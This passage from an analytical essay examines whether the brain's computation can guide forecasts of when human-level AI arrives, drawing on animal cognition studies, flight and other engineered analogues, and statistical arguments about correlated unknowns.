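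The study covered only eight conflicts, and its 60% figure comes from just 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, and they counted anyone who could think of no analogy as having used no method, so the structured forecasts came only from people who knew of comparable cases. They also tried pooling all 210 analogies and choosing the most common outcome, which is close to using a reference class. This was right 40% of the time. That is some evidence for relying on the most similar case when experts have several to choose from, though a difference of six points across eight conflicts could easily be luck.

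A later test found a smaller benefit. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked experts to estimate the results of two government programmes, including the percentage of eligible students who would buy a subsidised laptop. Twenty experts used unaided judgement, and another twenty first recalled and rated analogies. The second group was 8.4% more accurate on average. Its members made the final forecasts themselves instead of using a rule, and they recalled only about one analogy each. Those who recalled two or three seemed to do better.

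Neither experiment involved forecasting anything like the arrival of a new technology decades ahead, so the percentages do not carry over to AI. The difference between one case and several still matters. Human intelligence has appeared once, and a forecaster cannot calculate a frequency or a spread from a single case. Cotra's six anchors all describe that one event, so they are not six separate analogies. The lifetime, the genome and the evolutionary total are different measurements of how one species became intelligent, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among separate cases.

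### Brain size and ability across species

Other animals supply more cases and offer the best chance of finding the connection that Bartha requires, because a forecaster can check whether animals whose brains compute more are more intelligent. Nobody can measure an animal brain's computation in FLOP/s, so researchers use the brain's size or number of neurons instead.

The largest experiment of this kind supports the forecasters. In *The evolution of self-control*, MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal had to keep going round to the end instead of reaching straight for the visible food. Species with larger brains did better. Absolute brain size predicted the scores better than brain size relative to the body, as one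 would expect if total computation matters.

Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) found that ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws did about as well as great apes on the tube task, despite having far smaller brains. This is partly because birds' neurons are more tightly packed. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found that large parrots and members of the crow family have at least as many forebrain neurons as monkeys with much larger brains. Neuron counts therefore fit the evidence better than brain volume does. Moravec also had to choose between neuron count and volume when he scaled up from the retina.

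Neuron counts can rank species differently depending on which brain regions are included. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014) found about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human's. Almost 98% of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has about 5.6 billion, against roughly 16 billion in the human cortex. Humans rank higher only if one counts the cortex alone. There may be good reasons to do that, but the researcher already knows which species is supposed to rank higher, and with enough measures to choose from, it is not hard to find one that gives that ranking.

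There is also a reason to think the connection is causal. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and natural selection would be unlikely to preserve tissue that uses so much energy unless it did something useful. But this argument doesn't show that the benefit is greater intelligence, since an elephant also spends energy on its enormous cerebellum.

These comparisons make it likely that more computation brings more ability among animals with similarly built brains. Forecasters need a stronger connection than that. Apes and crows are both vertebrates and use the same basic kind of cell, yet they differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of tissue. The tests also rank species without measuring how far apart they are. The plastic tube test measures only self-control, and no scale of intelligence runs from jackdaws to people and shows how much computation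 general intelligence requires.

More computation does seem to bring more ability in machines, as the late success of old neural network designs suggests. Inferring this tendency from biology is therefore safe, but barely necessary, because people can observe it directly in AI systems. Moravec and Cotra use the brain to infer something more specific, the amount of computation needed for human-level ability. That amount could be much higher or lower in a machine than in the brain, even if ability rises with computation in both. Cotra's overhead is an attempt to estimate this difference.

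### Whether the brain is too different

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character called Chris Humbali, who keeps urging Yudkowsky to be humble, protests that anyone who dismisses the brain as too dissimilar is throwing away "the only base rate we have". (A base rate is a starting estimate taken from similar cases.)

Reid's argument shows what is wrong with that reply. Earth was the closest case available to him because it was the only inhabited planet he knew of, but that did not make it a good guide to Mars. Mill rejected the argument because so many properties that might matter to life were unknown. The philosopher Susan Stebbing judged it less harshly because Reid had concluded so little.

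Humbali suggests a more modest version of his case, that Moravec has at least shown that AI is unlikely while the best supercomputers perform only 10^7 operations per second, and that it would probably already exist if they could perform 10^19. Yudkowsky answers that a range this wide is more likely to contain the truth by coincidence. That is a reason to give the method little credit if the range is correct, but it does not show that the range is wrong. An analogy with the brain can support a conclusion this vague much more easily than it can support a median year for AI's arrival.

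Pointing out that two processes differ does little to refute an analogy unless the difference affects the conclusion. Yudkowsky's objection is strong against the evolution anchor, which compares one search for a design with another. Natural selection tested blind variations one generation at a time, whereas engineers plan ahead and learn from each other's failures. The anchor uses the amount of computation in evolution's search to estimate how much engineers will need, so differences in how the two searches work directly affect the estimate. Cotra partly agrees, since she believes engineers could improve on natural selection.

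Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against estimates that use only the brain's speed, because these compare two finished products. Whether evolution or an engineer designed the brain doesn't change its FLOP/s, and it matters to the comparison only if evolution tends to produce designs that use computation much better or much worse than engineers' designs. Yudkowsky thinks it does, and points out that neurons are slow and noisy. But these are claims about how brains work, which he has to defend separately from the claim that evolution is unlike engineering.

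The imaginary Moravec of the dialogue defends his forecast by contrasting evolution with engineering. He says that evolution has no foresight and still arrived at general intelligence with about 10^13 operations per second, so people with that much computing power should not find it very hard to do the same. This supplies the sort of covering fact Norton asks for, that engineers need no more computation than evolution's design uses. But the evidence for it is poor. In Christiano's survey, human technologies tended to need more energy to run than their natural counterparts. Energy is not computation, but the survey doesn't support the idea that foresight quickly lets engineers match nature's efficiency.

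Yudkowsky replies that by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of the day should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. Spiders are a good test of Moravec's rule because computers had supposedly overtaken their brains long before. The example counts against the view that a fast enough machine will soon have the corresponding abilities. It counts less against Cotra's forecast, since she expects a brain-sized model to be useless until somebody has also paid to train it, and researchers had not spent large sums on training artificial spiders.

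Humbali also assumes too quickly that nobody has any other base rate. Christiano's survey provides a small reference class of machines that do something nature already did. Engineers have built many such machines, including aircraft, and a forecaster can check how well the artificial version's requirements could have been predicted from the natural one.

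## Flight and other machines with a counterpart in nature

Aircraft allow a simple version of that check, because we know when powered flight began and what engines could do at the time. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines an optimist of the late 1800s who reasons about flying machines much as Moravec reasoned about thinking ones. The optimist argues that birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so people should be able to build winged machines that do the same. The optimist thinks the main obstacle is the engine, and that once engines match a bird's muscles in power per kilogram, the remaining details should take only a few years.

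A sceptic replies that nobody knows how birds soar long distances without flapping, or how they steer without crashing, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce them. Kokotajlo sides with the optimist. He wants to defend a similar forecast for AI, that human-level systems will arrive within a few years of when researchers can train a brain-sized network for the length of a human life. This forecast is close to Cotra's lifetime anchor.

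### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo chose power-to-weight ratio by intuition, before he had any figures. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the ratio for the Wright brothers' engine and found that it was close to that of bird muscle. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected data on other engines, mostly from before 1910. Their ratio rose over the years, and powered flight came at about the time it matched that of bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and wind-tunnel experiments determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

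Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines, and for most steam engines he had only the weight of the whole locomotive, of which the engine might be half. The figure for birds comes from a single species. These gaps probably don't affect the result much, since halving a locomotive's weight only doubles its power-to-weight ratio, and Kokotajlo thinks the search would have found an engine far ahead of its time. A more serious limitation is that the graph covers only one invention of the aeroplane, however many engines it includes.

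Kokotajlo also estimates that a fit person's muscles at peak effort produce about a tenth as much power per kilogram as a bird's. Later designers nevertheless built aircraft that fly on human power. One of them, the Gossamer Albatross, crossed the English Channel, and the research group AI Impacts includes it in *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020). Flight therefore doesn't require as much power per kilogram as bird muscle produces. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that intelligence doesn't require as much computation as the brain uses.

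Kokotajlo explains the timing by arguing that spare power makes the design problem easier. Strong engines let simple, wasteful designs fly, so inventors have more workable designs to find. He does not think a bigger engine makes a bad design work, and he says Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with a hundred times the power. He expects extra size and training time to help AI researchers in the same way that engine power helped inventors. His example of an easy design was a U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity and a rotor on each tip. He later conceded that a low centre of gravity would not keep it stable, so even with unlimited power someone would have had to work out how to control it.

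### Why the brain would look complicated anyway

Most of Kokotajlo's essay is about a common argument against early AI. A critic picks some property of the brain that seems important, points out that nobody can reproduce it and that evolution took a long time to produce it, and concludes that AI must be far away. Kokotajlo thinks this is almost no evidence at all. Suppose engineers could match human abilities with a simple network ten times the size of the brain, trained for ten times as long. He gives several reasons why the brain would still be intricate, efficient and hard to understand:

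- A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy, make its owner less mobile and make birth harder. Natural selection favours anything that gets the same ability out of less tissue.
- Ten times as much learning would require a much longer childhood, with more chances to be eaten. Instincts are safer.
- Natural selection already acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations, so the search for clever refinements costs almost nothing extra.
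- An animal without instincts might be very capable and still leave no offspring. Much of the brain's complexity may serve to point its abilities towards reproduction.
- Evolved things tend to puzzle people even when a simple machine can do the same job. Before the Wright brothers, observers who watched buzzards glide guessed that the birds drew some mysterious lifting essence from the air, and there is still no complete theory of flapping flight.

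Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the argument precise:

New odds that AI is hard = old odds × P(complex brain if AI is hard) / P(complex brain if AI is easy)

If a complex brain is almost certain in both cases, the fraction is close to one and the odds barely change. For example, probabilities of 100% and 99% change even odds to 1.01 to 1.

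A critic who thinks a missing property matters therefore has to show two things:

1. Transformative AI probably needs the property. Aircraft did not need to flap, soar or take off from rough ground.
2. Researchers probably won't work out how to supply it soon after they have enough size and training time. They can search for designs more efficiently than evolution did, enlarge the network to make the search easier, and borrow ideas from biology.

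Kokotajlo thinks a critic could make a respectable case of this kind about data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. He is not persuaded, because someone in 1895 could have made equally plausible cases about energy efficiency and flight control. Aircraft didn't need a bird's energy efficiency, and control wasn't hard enough to delay them long.

This is a good answer to people who only list differences between brains and neural networks, but it also makes the brain less useful to forecasters. If natural selection used clever design to save tissue, a simple design will need more computation than the brain does, and the argument sets no limit on how much more. Kokotajlo only supposes a factor of ten. The brain would look the same if the factor were a million, so its appearance can't be used to estimate the overhead. Kokotajlo himself thinks the biggest source of uncertainty about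 when AI will arrive is how much "special sauce" it needs, meaning ingenuity beyond size and training.

### Measures that disagree

AI Impacts compared the energy that two animals and nine machines use to fly. The simplest measure is distance per unit of energy. A monarch butterfly can fly between 100 and 600 kilometres on a kilojoule. The best machine, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel, manages 32 metres, and a Boeing 747 about two millimetres. Because the 747 carries hundreds of people, AI Impacts also multiplied the distance by the weight of the flier. On that measure the wandering albatross, the better of the two animals, beats the 747 by a factor of only two to eight. Going by the central estimates, the butterfly is 170 million times better than the 747 on the first measure and three times worse on the second.

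These figures would have been a poor guide to predicting the aeroplane. The Wright Flyer used about fifty times as much energy as an albatross to move a given weight a given distance. A forecaster who expected flight only when machines became as efficient as the albatross would have been wrong, because they still haven't. The earliest aircraft in the sample to beat the butterfly's efficiency is the P-51 Mustang, a fighter from the Second World War. Only a forecast based on power per kilogram gets the decade right.

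AI Impacts treats its results as weak evidence, because its researchers chose the cases informally and neither the animals nor most of the machines were optimized only for energy efficiency. The researchers noticed that all eleven fliers fall within two orders of magnitude of each other on the weight-adjusted measure, and took this as some evidence of a natural limit. If there is such a limit, birds are informative about aircraft because both move through the same air.

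Christiano's survey, *How Much Worse are Human Engineered Artifacts than Evolution*, covers more kinds of machine but uses rougher numbers. A dialysis machine, for example, draws two or three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which averages 170 watts. Christiano guesses that the kidneys use half a watt, because they make up about half a percent of the body's mass and the whole body runs on 80 watts. The machine therefore uses a few hundred times as much energy as the kidneys.

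Cameras are harder to compare with eyes, because a camera can be better in one respect and worse in another. The most balanced camera Christiano found, from 2003, used ten times as much power as an eye, had a tenth of the eye's resolution in time and was a hundredth as precise. Multiplying these differences gives a gap of a factor of 10,000. Christiano thinks this overstates the eye's advantage, since it assumes that the eye achieves its best sharpness, speed and night vision at once. He lowers the estimate to between 1,000 and 10,000.

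The table combines his figures with those for flight.

| Machine and natural counterpart | Measure | How the machine compares |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine and bird muscle | Power per kilogram | About equal when powered flight began |
| Best aircraft and best flying animal | Weight × distance per unit of energy | 2 to 8 times worse |
| Best aircraft and best flying animal | Distance per unit of energy | 3,000 to 20,000 times worse |
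| Solar cell and leaf | Share of sunlight converted | Up to 10 times better |
| Solar cell and leaf | Time to earn back the energy spent on making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Solar cell and leaf | Energy spent on making it | A million times worse |
| Camera and eye | Overall performance for a given power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Camera and eye | Energy spent on making it, per pixel | A million times worse |
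| Robot arm and human arm | Weight lifted per kilogram of arm | 20 times worse |
| Artificial heart and heart | Energy to run | 10 to 100 times worse |

Solar cells range from ten times better than leaves to a million times worse, depending on the measure. Whether motors outperform muscles also depends on the measure. Engines caught up with bird muscle in power per kilogram more than a century ago, but the industrial robot arm in Christiano's comparison weighs 20 kilograms without its power source and lifts 5, while a human arm weighs 4 and lifts 20.

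The largest gaps are in manufacturing, where the estimates are least reliable, and Christiano says he has little confidence in them. He converts a machine's price into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour, so wages and profits count as energy for the machine but not for the body. He thinks this could exaggerate nature's advantage by up to a factor of ten. His figure for leaves assumes that ten square metres of leaf weigh 40 grams, although the weight he gives for rice leaves implies 200 to 500. It also implies that a plant takes about a minute to capture the energy needed to grow it, whereas the fastest-growing plants take half a day to double in size.

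### What the cases can prove

Despite this variety, Christiano found the gap between engineers and evolution "surprisingly small and surprisingly consistent". Cotra's overhead depends on that consistency, because a forecaster has reason to expect a similar gap for minds only if the gap is similar for kidneys, cameras and wings.

The gap might be steady if engineers and natural selection are both far from the best possible design on most problems. The difference between them may then depend mainly on how well each searches for designs, and only a little on the problem, so engineers should catch up at similar speeds in different fields. Christiano's short histories do not fit this very well. He estimates that chips became about a thousand times more energy-efficient between 2000 and roughly 2018. Solar panels had become only a hundred times cheaper since the 1960s. This test is crude because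 price and energy efficiency are different measures, but it does not support a steady gap.

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, raised a more basic problem, which Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Most of the comparisons have little to do with how good machine-learning algorithms were in 2020. Comparisons with kidneys and leaves would have given much the same overhead for the algorithms of 2000 or 2040, even though algorithms improve about 250-fold in twenty years at roughly the rate Cotra assumed. This is a serious objection, because she uses the overhead to describe the methods of one particular year. The comparison with chips would have given a very different result in 2000, but the difference would have come from hardware rather than algorithms.

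A survey of existing machines also leaves out the ones nobody has managed to build, which makes the gap between machines and their natural counterparts look smaller and more consistent than it is. Christiano notes that many artificial organs would be useless if they were a hundred times less efficient than the real ones, so nobody has invested in building them. People also understand many of the liver's functions too poorly to copy them. Until someone builds a human-level AI, it might belong with these missing cases.

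Leaving out machines with no natural counterpart has the opposite effect. Animals have no wheels and axles, so a list of natural designs and their imitations omits the wheel, although it is one of the best ways to move a load over land. A forecaster who waited for mechanical legs as good as a horse's would have failed to foresee the railway, and Yudkowsky expects brain-based forecasts of AI to fail in the same way.

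Kokotajlo named power-to-weight before seeing the engine data, and he counts this as a successful prediction. The data could have proved him wrong. But he chose that quantity more than a century after the Wright brothers, when anyone interested in aircraft knows roughly how they work. The optimist of the 1800s would have had to choose without that knowledge.

Alexander illustrates how badly such a choice can go by imagining a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will travel through space. The moon travels through space, so the scientist assumes that a ship will too once it is as big as the moon. The largest ship is 200 metres long, and ships double in length every 18 years. Alexander makes the moon 350 kilometres wide, about a tenth of its true width, so that the answer comes out as 2052, the year of Cotra's median. The forecast fails because a ship's size has nothing to do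 with reaching space. Power per kilogram does affect flight, since an aircraft has to lift its own engine. Kokotajlo points to evidence that larger neural networks perform better, but acknowledges that he has not explained why size and training time should be the key variables for AI.

He calls flight weak evidence for his forecast, but says it would be strong evidence if flight were typical. Testing that requires starting from a list of problems instead of a list of successful machines. *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, by AI Impacts, lists more than 30 problems, from jumping to producing light. AI Impacts planned to record how long engineers took to go from half of nature's performance to matching and then doubling it, and how closely the first machine to match nature resembled nature's design. It published the plan without results.

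Flight may not be typical. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved it separately, while human intelligence evolved once, which suggests that flight is an easier problem. Fusion power, whose natural counterpart is the sun, has developed very differently from flight. Experimental reactors passed the temperature of the sun's core decades ago, but engineers are still working on a commercial power station.

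## When two unknowns are correlated

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky's general objection is that forecasters don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first human-level AI will use it. He says that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock", and that "these two ignorant distributions should not assert much internal correlation". A distribution assigns a probability to each possible value. He means that a forecaster who is unsure of both figures has little reason to expect them to be high together or low together.

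Not knowing two quantities doesn't tell us whether they are related. Someone who has never met either of two sisters doesn't know how tall they are, but on hearing that one is very tall would guess that the other is taller than average, because sisters share parents. The news wouldn't change their guess about the length of a river in Peru. Yudkowsky's principle therefore needs support from some claim about brains and machines, and can't rest on ignorance alone.

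### Similar, informative or limiting

People who call the brain a guide to AI may be making any of three claims:

- The brain's figure and the AI's figure are probably close to each other.
- Learning the brain's figure should change the estimate for the AI.
- The brain's figure sets a limit on the AI's.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. Two dice often show similar numbers, but seeing one doesn't help you predict the other. The price of a car in dollars is far from its price in yen, but anyone who knows the exchange rate can calculate one from the other. The weight of a packed suitcase is an upper limit on the weight of the shoes inside it, though the shoes may weigh only a tenth as much.

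Moravec's forecast works only if human-level AI needs about as much computing power as the brain has. Cotra's can work even if the two amounts are far apart, as long as she can estimate the overhead between them. Yudkowsky's remark about keys and locks disputes the claim that knowing one amount helps estimate the other, but he also denies that they are probably close. He says people might build human-level AI with less hardware than the brain has or with more, and that nobody can even say the two are equally likely.

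Yudkowsky does accept the brain's computation as an upper limit on how much general intelligence requires, as in Carlsmith's comparison with a bridge, and he expects a skilled builder to manage with less. In the dialogue, Humbali objects that perhaps the only way to get general intelligence is to simulate the brain one neurotransmitter at a time, which would take far more computation than counting spikes suggests. Yudkowsky finds this wildly implausible, but he allows that slower chemical changes inside neurons could matter. So the limit holds only if the count includes everything in the brain that matters to intelligence.

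If the brain's useful computation sets an upper limit on the smallest amount sufficient for AI, the two unknowns are dependent. Finding that 10^13 FLOP/s covers everything useful the brain does would rule out 10^14 as the smallest sufficient amount. But Cotra and Moravec want to know what the first successful builders will need, which could be far above that minimum. Yudkowsky can therefore accept the limit and still think the brain's figure is almost no help in predicting when AI will arrive.

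### An example in powers of ten

Two unknowns are independent if learning the value of one would not change the estimate of the other. Correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely the relationship between two quantities follows a straight line. Independent quantities have a correlation of zero. Quantities with zero correlation aren't always independent, because they can be related along a curve, but they are independent for the bell curves in this example.

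Powers of ten make the arithmetic easy, since multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Let B be the exponent of the brain's FLOP/s, so that B = 15 stands for 10^15. Let R be the exponent of the overhead and A the exponent of the FLOP/s an AI system needs. Then:

A = B + R

Suppose B has an average of 15 and a standard deviation of 1, and R has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation measures spread, and in a bell curve about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the average. The averages are Cotra's central figures. The spreads are only for illustration, though the one for B puts about 95% of the probability between 10^13 and 10^17, the range Carlsmith got by counting signals at synapses.

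If B and R are independent, their squared standard deviations add up:

Standard deviation of A = √(1² + 2²) = √5 = 2.24

The correlation between A and B is then 1 / 2.24, or 0.45.

Suppose neuroscientists establish that B is exactly 15. The spread of A falls only from 2.24 to 2.00, because all the uncertainty about the overhead remains. In ordinary numbers, the typical error falls from a factor of about 170 in either direction to a factor of 100. Learning the overhead exactly would instead cut the spread to 1.00. If the neuroscientists found that B was 17, the estimate for A would rise from 16 to 18, a hundredfold increase, but would remain almost as uncertain as before.

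Yudkowsky's principle, in its strict form, makes A independent of B. If B then turns out to be 17, the estimate for A stays at 16, so the estimate for R must fall. A forecaster who had expected a machine to need ten times as much computation as the brain must now expect it to need a tenth as much. On average, R falls by one for each unit that B rises.

So A and R cannot both be independent of B. In the table, only the correlation between B and R varies, and the spread of each stays fixed.

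| Correlation between B and R | Spread of A | Change in the estimate for A when B rises by 1 | Correlation between A and B | Spread of A after learning B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 1.00 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| -0.5 | 1.73 | 0 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 2.24 | +1 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | +2 | 0.76 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 3.00 | +3 | 1 | 0 |

There are arguments for both kinds of independence, and neither is a neutral starting point. Christiano based his overhead figures on kidneys, cameras and solar cells, so a new count of the brain's synapses would give him no reason to change them. This favours keeping R independent of B.

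On the other hand, some of the uncertainty about B comes from not knowing which of the brain's activities count as computation. In Carlsmith's V100 example, counting every transistor gives far too high a figure. A second chip could do the same work at the V100's real speed, so the inflated count should lower the estimate of the overhead without changing the estimate of the requirement. Yudkowsky's assumption is therefore better when a high figure for the brain might be this sort of overcount.

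The correlation also matters less to the forecast than Yudkowsky's wording suggests. The average of A is 15 + 1 = 16 in every row of the table. If neuroscientists measured B exactly, no uncertainty about the brain would remain to be correlated with anything, but Yudkowsky and Cotra would still disagree about AI because they would disagree about R.

His position is easier to defend as a claim that nobody knows much about the overhead. If R has a standard deviation of 5 instead of 2 and stays independent of B, the correlation between A and B drops to 0.20, which fits his phrase "not much". Learning B exactly then cuts the standard deviation of A only from 5.10 to 5.00. This reading requires forecasters to admit that they might be wrong about the overhead by many orders of magnitude, but it doesn't require the overhead to shrink whenever the brain's figure grows.

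### What to assume when nobody knows

Some statisticians would settle the matter with the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the principle is to choose the most even distribution that fits what is known. Suppose two switches are each equally likely to be on or off. If they are unrelated, each of the four combinations has a probability of one quarter. If they always match, only two combinations are possible, each with a probability of one half. Entropy is higher when the switches are unrelated, so under this principle someone who knows only the separate probabilities should treat the switches as independent. Maximum entropy gives independence whenever a person knows the separate distributions of two quantities and nothing about how the quantities are related.

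Whether this favours Yudkowsky depends on which two distributions the forecaster starts with. If they are for B and A, the principle makes B and A independent, as he recommends. Cotra instead starts with B and a rough distribution for the overhead, R, and derives her estimate for A from them. The principle then makes B and R independent, as her calculation assumes. To use the principle against her, Yudkowsky would need a distribution for A that isn't based on the brain, but he says people know almost nothing about how much computing power AI requires.

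Risk analysts often assume that two failures are independent simply because they lack data on how the failures are related. In a report for Sandia National Laboratories, *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (2004), Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues describe the idea that analysts may ignore dependence as one of several "pernicious myths" in their field. They want analysts to calculate the range of possible answers rather than assume independence.

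For example, an explosion might require both a fuel leak, with a probability of 0.001, and a spark, with a probability of 0.002. If the two are independent, the probability of both is two in a million. Without that assumption it could be zero, if one event rules out the other, or as high as one in a thousand, if every leak comes with a spark. These limits are named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

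max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b)

Here a and b are the separate probabilities. The upper limit is 500 times the figure for independence. Dependence has much less effect on the probability that at least one of the two events happens, which is between 0.002 and 0.003 however the events are related.

Analysts can narrow the range if they know whether the correlation is positive or negative. Two parts with the same supplier and repair history tend to fail together, so the probability that both fail is at least as high as it would be if they were independent. Two safety systems can be negatively correlated if one always switches on first for a certain kind of alarm. That system takes most of the wear from those alarms, so the two may be less likely to fail together than independent systems would be.

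Ferson and Kreinovich (2006), in *Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals*, distinguish independence from what they call nondependence. Two quantities are nondependent if any value of one could occur with any value of the other. Independence is a much stronger claim because it also fixes how often each pair occurs. Someone who says "I know of no connection between brains and AI" has grounds to claim nondependence at most.

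In the example in powers of ten, the bounding approach gives A a standard deviation between 1 and 3. If the forecaster is sure that a higher figure for the brain would never raise the estimate of the overhead, the range narrows to between 1 and 2.24. Giving a range is more honest than assuming independence, but it is hard to use. Unless the forecaster can rule out a positive relation, a rise of one in B could lower the estimate for A by one or raise it by three. A reactor designer can plan for the worst end of a range, but a forecaster who publishes a probability for each year has to choose a specific relation between B and the overhead, and needs some reason for the choice.

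### Two unknowns with the same cause

There can be good reason to treat two unknowns as dependent even when nothing physical connects them. In 1981 the nuclear risk analysts Apostolakis and Kaplan considered components whose failure rates are estimated from the same data. An analyst who is wrong about one such component is wrong about all of them in the same direction.

Suppose a pipe has two valves of the same model, and the accident happens only if both fail. There is a 90% chance that the model is good and each valve fails one time in 1,000, and a 10% chance that it is bad and each fails one time in ten. The average probability of failure is:

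0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

An analyst who treats the valves as independent multiplies this figure by itself and gets about one in 8,400. But both valves are good or both are bad, so the right calculation squares each rate before averaging:

0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0010

The probability that both valves fail is one in 1,000, more than eight times what it would be if the failures were independent. If the analyst sees the first valve fail, the probability that the second will fail rises from about 1% to about 9%. It rises because the first failure shows that the valve model is probably bad, not because one failure caused the other.

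The effect can be much larger. Kim, Park and Jang (2014), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Interfacing Systems LOCA Frequency*, recalculated the risk of a particular coolant leak in South Korean nuclear power plants. In the most likely route to the leak, two motor-operated valves in a row rupture. Treating the uncertainties about the valves as separate gives a frequency of 1.77 × 10^-9 per year, or once in more than 500 million years. Treating them as a single uncertainty gives 5.06 × 10^-7 per year, or once in about two million years, 286 times as often.

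Most of that increase comes from the very wide range the analysts assumed for the valves' rupture rate, which reflected how little they knew about these valves. With newer data and a narrower range, Kim and colleagues found an increase of only about four times. The correlation matters more when people are more uncertain about the shared cause. The American industry standard for such studies, as described in guidance from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), requires all but the simplest analyses to account for this "state-of-knowledge correlation", at least where it is significant.

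This is a counterexample to Yudkowsky's principle in its general form. The analyst knows neither valve's failure rate, yet each rate is excellent evidence about the other because they are the same unknown. The case also weakens one of his supporting arguments. Yudkowsky says that anyone who learned in detail how brains and AI systems use computation would see huge differences and give up the comparison, so people should expect this and give it up now. But an analyst who learned both valves' failure rates would also stop using one to estimate the other, and was still right to do so before learning them. Part of Yudkowsky's argument still holds, because anyone who expects to find large differences should already allow for a very wide range of overheads.

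Two valves of the same model are an easy case because a single number describes both. A brain and a computer differ much more, so the forecaster has to say which unknown they share.

### Learning about black holes from a tank of water

Physicists have the same difficulty with black holes. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off faint heat radiation, but nobody has observed it. In 1981 William Unruh noticed that sound in a moving fluid can obey equations of the same form as those Hawking used. Where the fluid flows faster than sound, sound waves cannot escape upstream, much as light cannot escape a black hole. Experimenters have since built such "dumb holes" in water tanks and in clouds of very cold atoms, and some have reported the equivalent of Hawking's radiation.

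Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, use probability theory to ask whether these experiments are evidence about real black holes. If the theories of fluids and black holes rest on unrelated assumptions, seeing the radiation in a tank does not change the probability that black holes emit it, because the matching equations could be a coincidence.

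The experiments become evidence about black holes if the two cases share an assumption that might be false. Hawking's calculation traces the radiation back to waves so short that the underlying theory should no longer apply to them. The calculation for fluids has a similar flaw, because it involves sound waves shorter than the distance between molecules. Success in the tank makes it more likely that these very short waves make no real difference to the radiation, which in turn makes radiation from black holes more likely.

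Some invented numbers show how the evidence is passed on. Suppose X has a probability of 50%. If X is true, the experiment succeeds 80% of the time and Hawking's theory of black holes is right with a probability of 90%. If X is false, these figures are 20% and 30%. Before the experiment, the theory has a probability of 60%. A success raises the probability of X to 80%, and the probability of the theory becomes:

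0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

If people were already 99% sure of X, the same success would raise their confidence in the theory only from 89.4% to 89.8%. Trivial similarities therefore provide almost no evidence. Dardashti and colleagues point out that any two systems share some assumptions, such as the number of dimensions of space, but people are so sure of these that an experiment cannot make them noticeably surer. Similarly, knowing that brains and computers both obey the laws of physics doesn't help us use the FLOP/s of one to estimate the FLOP/s of the other.

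However many different fluids the experimenters try, they can at most become certain of X, and in the example the theory would then be 90% likely. The remaining doubt is about things specific to black holes. Similarly, even perfect knowledge of every animal's brain would leave forecasters unsure about whatever is specific to machines.

The philosophers Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich object in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2021) that such arguments beg the question. To apply the result to black holes, a physicist has to assume that the theory describes black holes properly, which is what the experiment was meant to support.

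Two of them make a related criticism in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Linnemann and Wüthrich 2026). The size of the effect depends on how likely X was to begin with and on how much X matters to black holes (90% against 30% in the example). Physicists have only theoretical arguments for these numbers, and changing them changes the conclusion a great deal. Linnemann and Wüthrich compare this with how astronomers treat gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. Astronomers began with rough assumptions about the masses and spins of the black holes, tested how much their results depended on those assumptions, and later replaced them with statistics from many collisions. For one collision, this lowered the estimated mass of the larger black hole from 45 to 38 times that of the sun. Until scientists can do something similar here, they take such a result as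 a reason to investigate further and don't treat it as confirmed.

Linnemann and Wüthrich add a dilemma that closely fits the brain analogy. Physicists can justify the link between black holes and the tank only if they understand black holes at very small scales, and with that understanding they can predict the radiation directly, without the tank. A forecaster who understood how future AI will use computation could likewise estimate how much it will need without looking at the brain.

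The dilemma is less severe for forecasters, because knowledge comes in degrees and they can test part of the link. Machines already do some things that brains do, such as recognising objects, and comparisons like Carlsmith's of image classifiers with the visual cortex give a rough idea of how the computing requirements are related. Forecasters also need only a probability, not strict confirmation, and weak evidence can legitimately change a probability a little. But the criticism applies to anyone who picks a strength for the link by intuition and then reports the resulting date as if it were derived from the brain.

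### How understandable intelligence is

Some researchers proposed a common factor for AI forecasting more than a decade before Yudkowsky wrote his dialogue. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, ask how far efficient methods for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as much of physics does. The alternative is that intelligence is a large collection of special tricks. They argue that the answer affects several unknowns at once. The more intelligible intelligence is, the more people should expect that:

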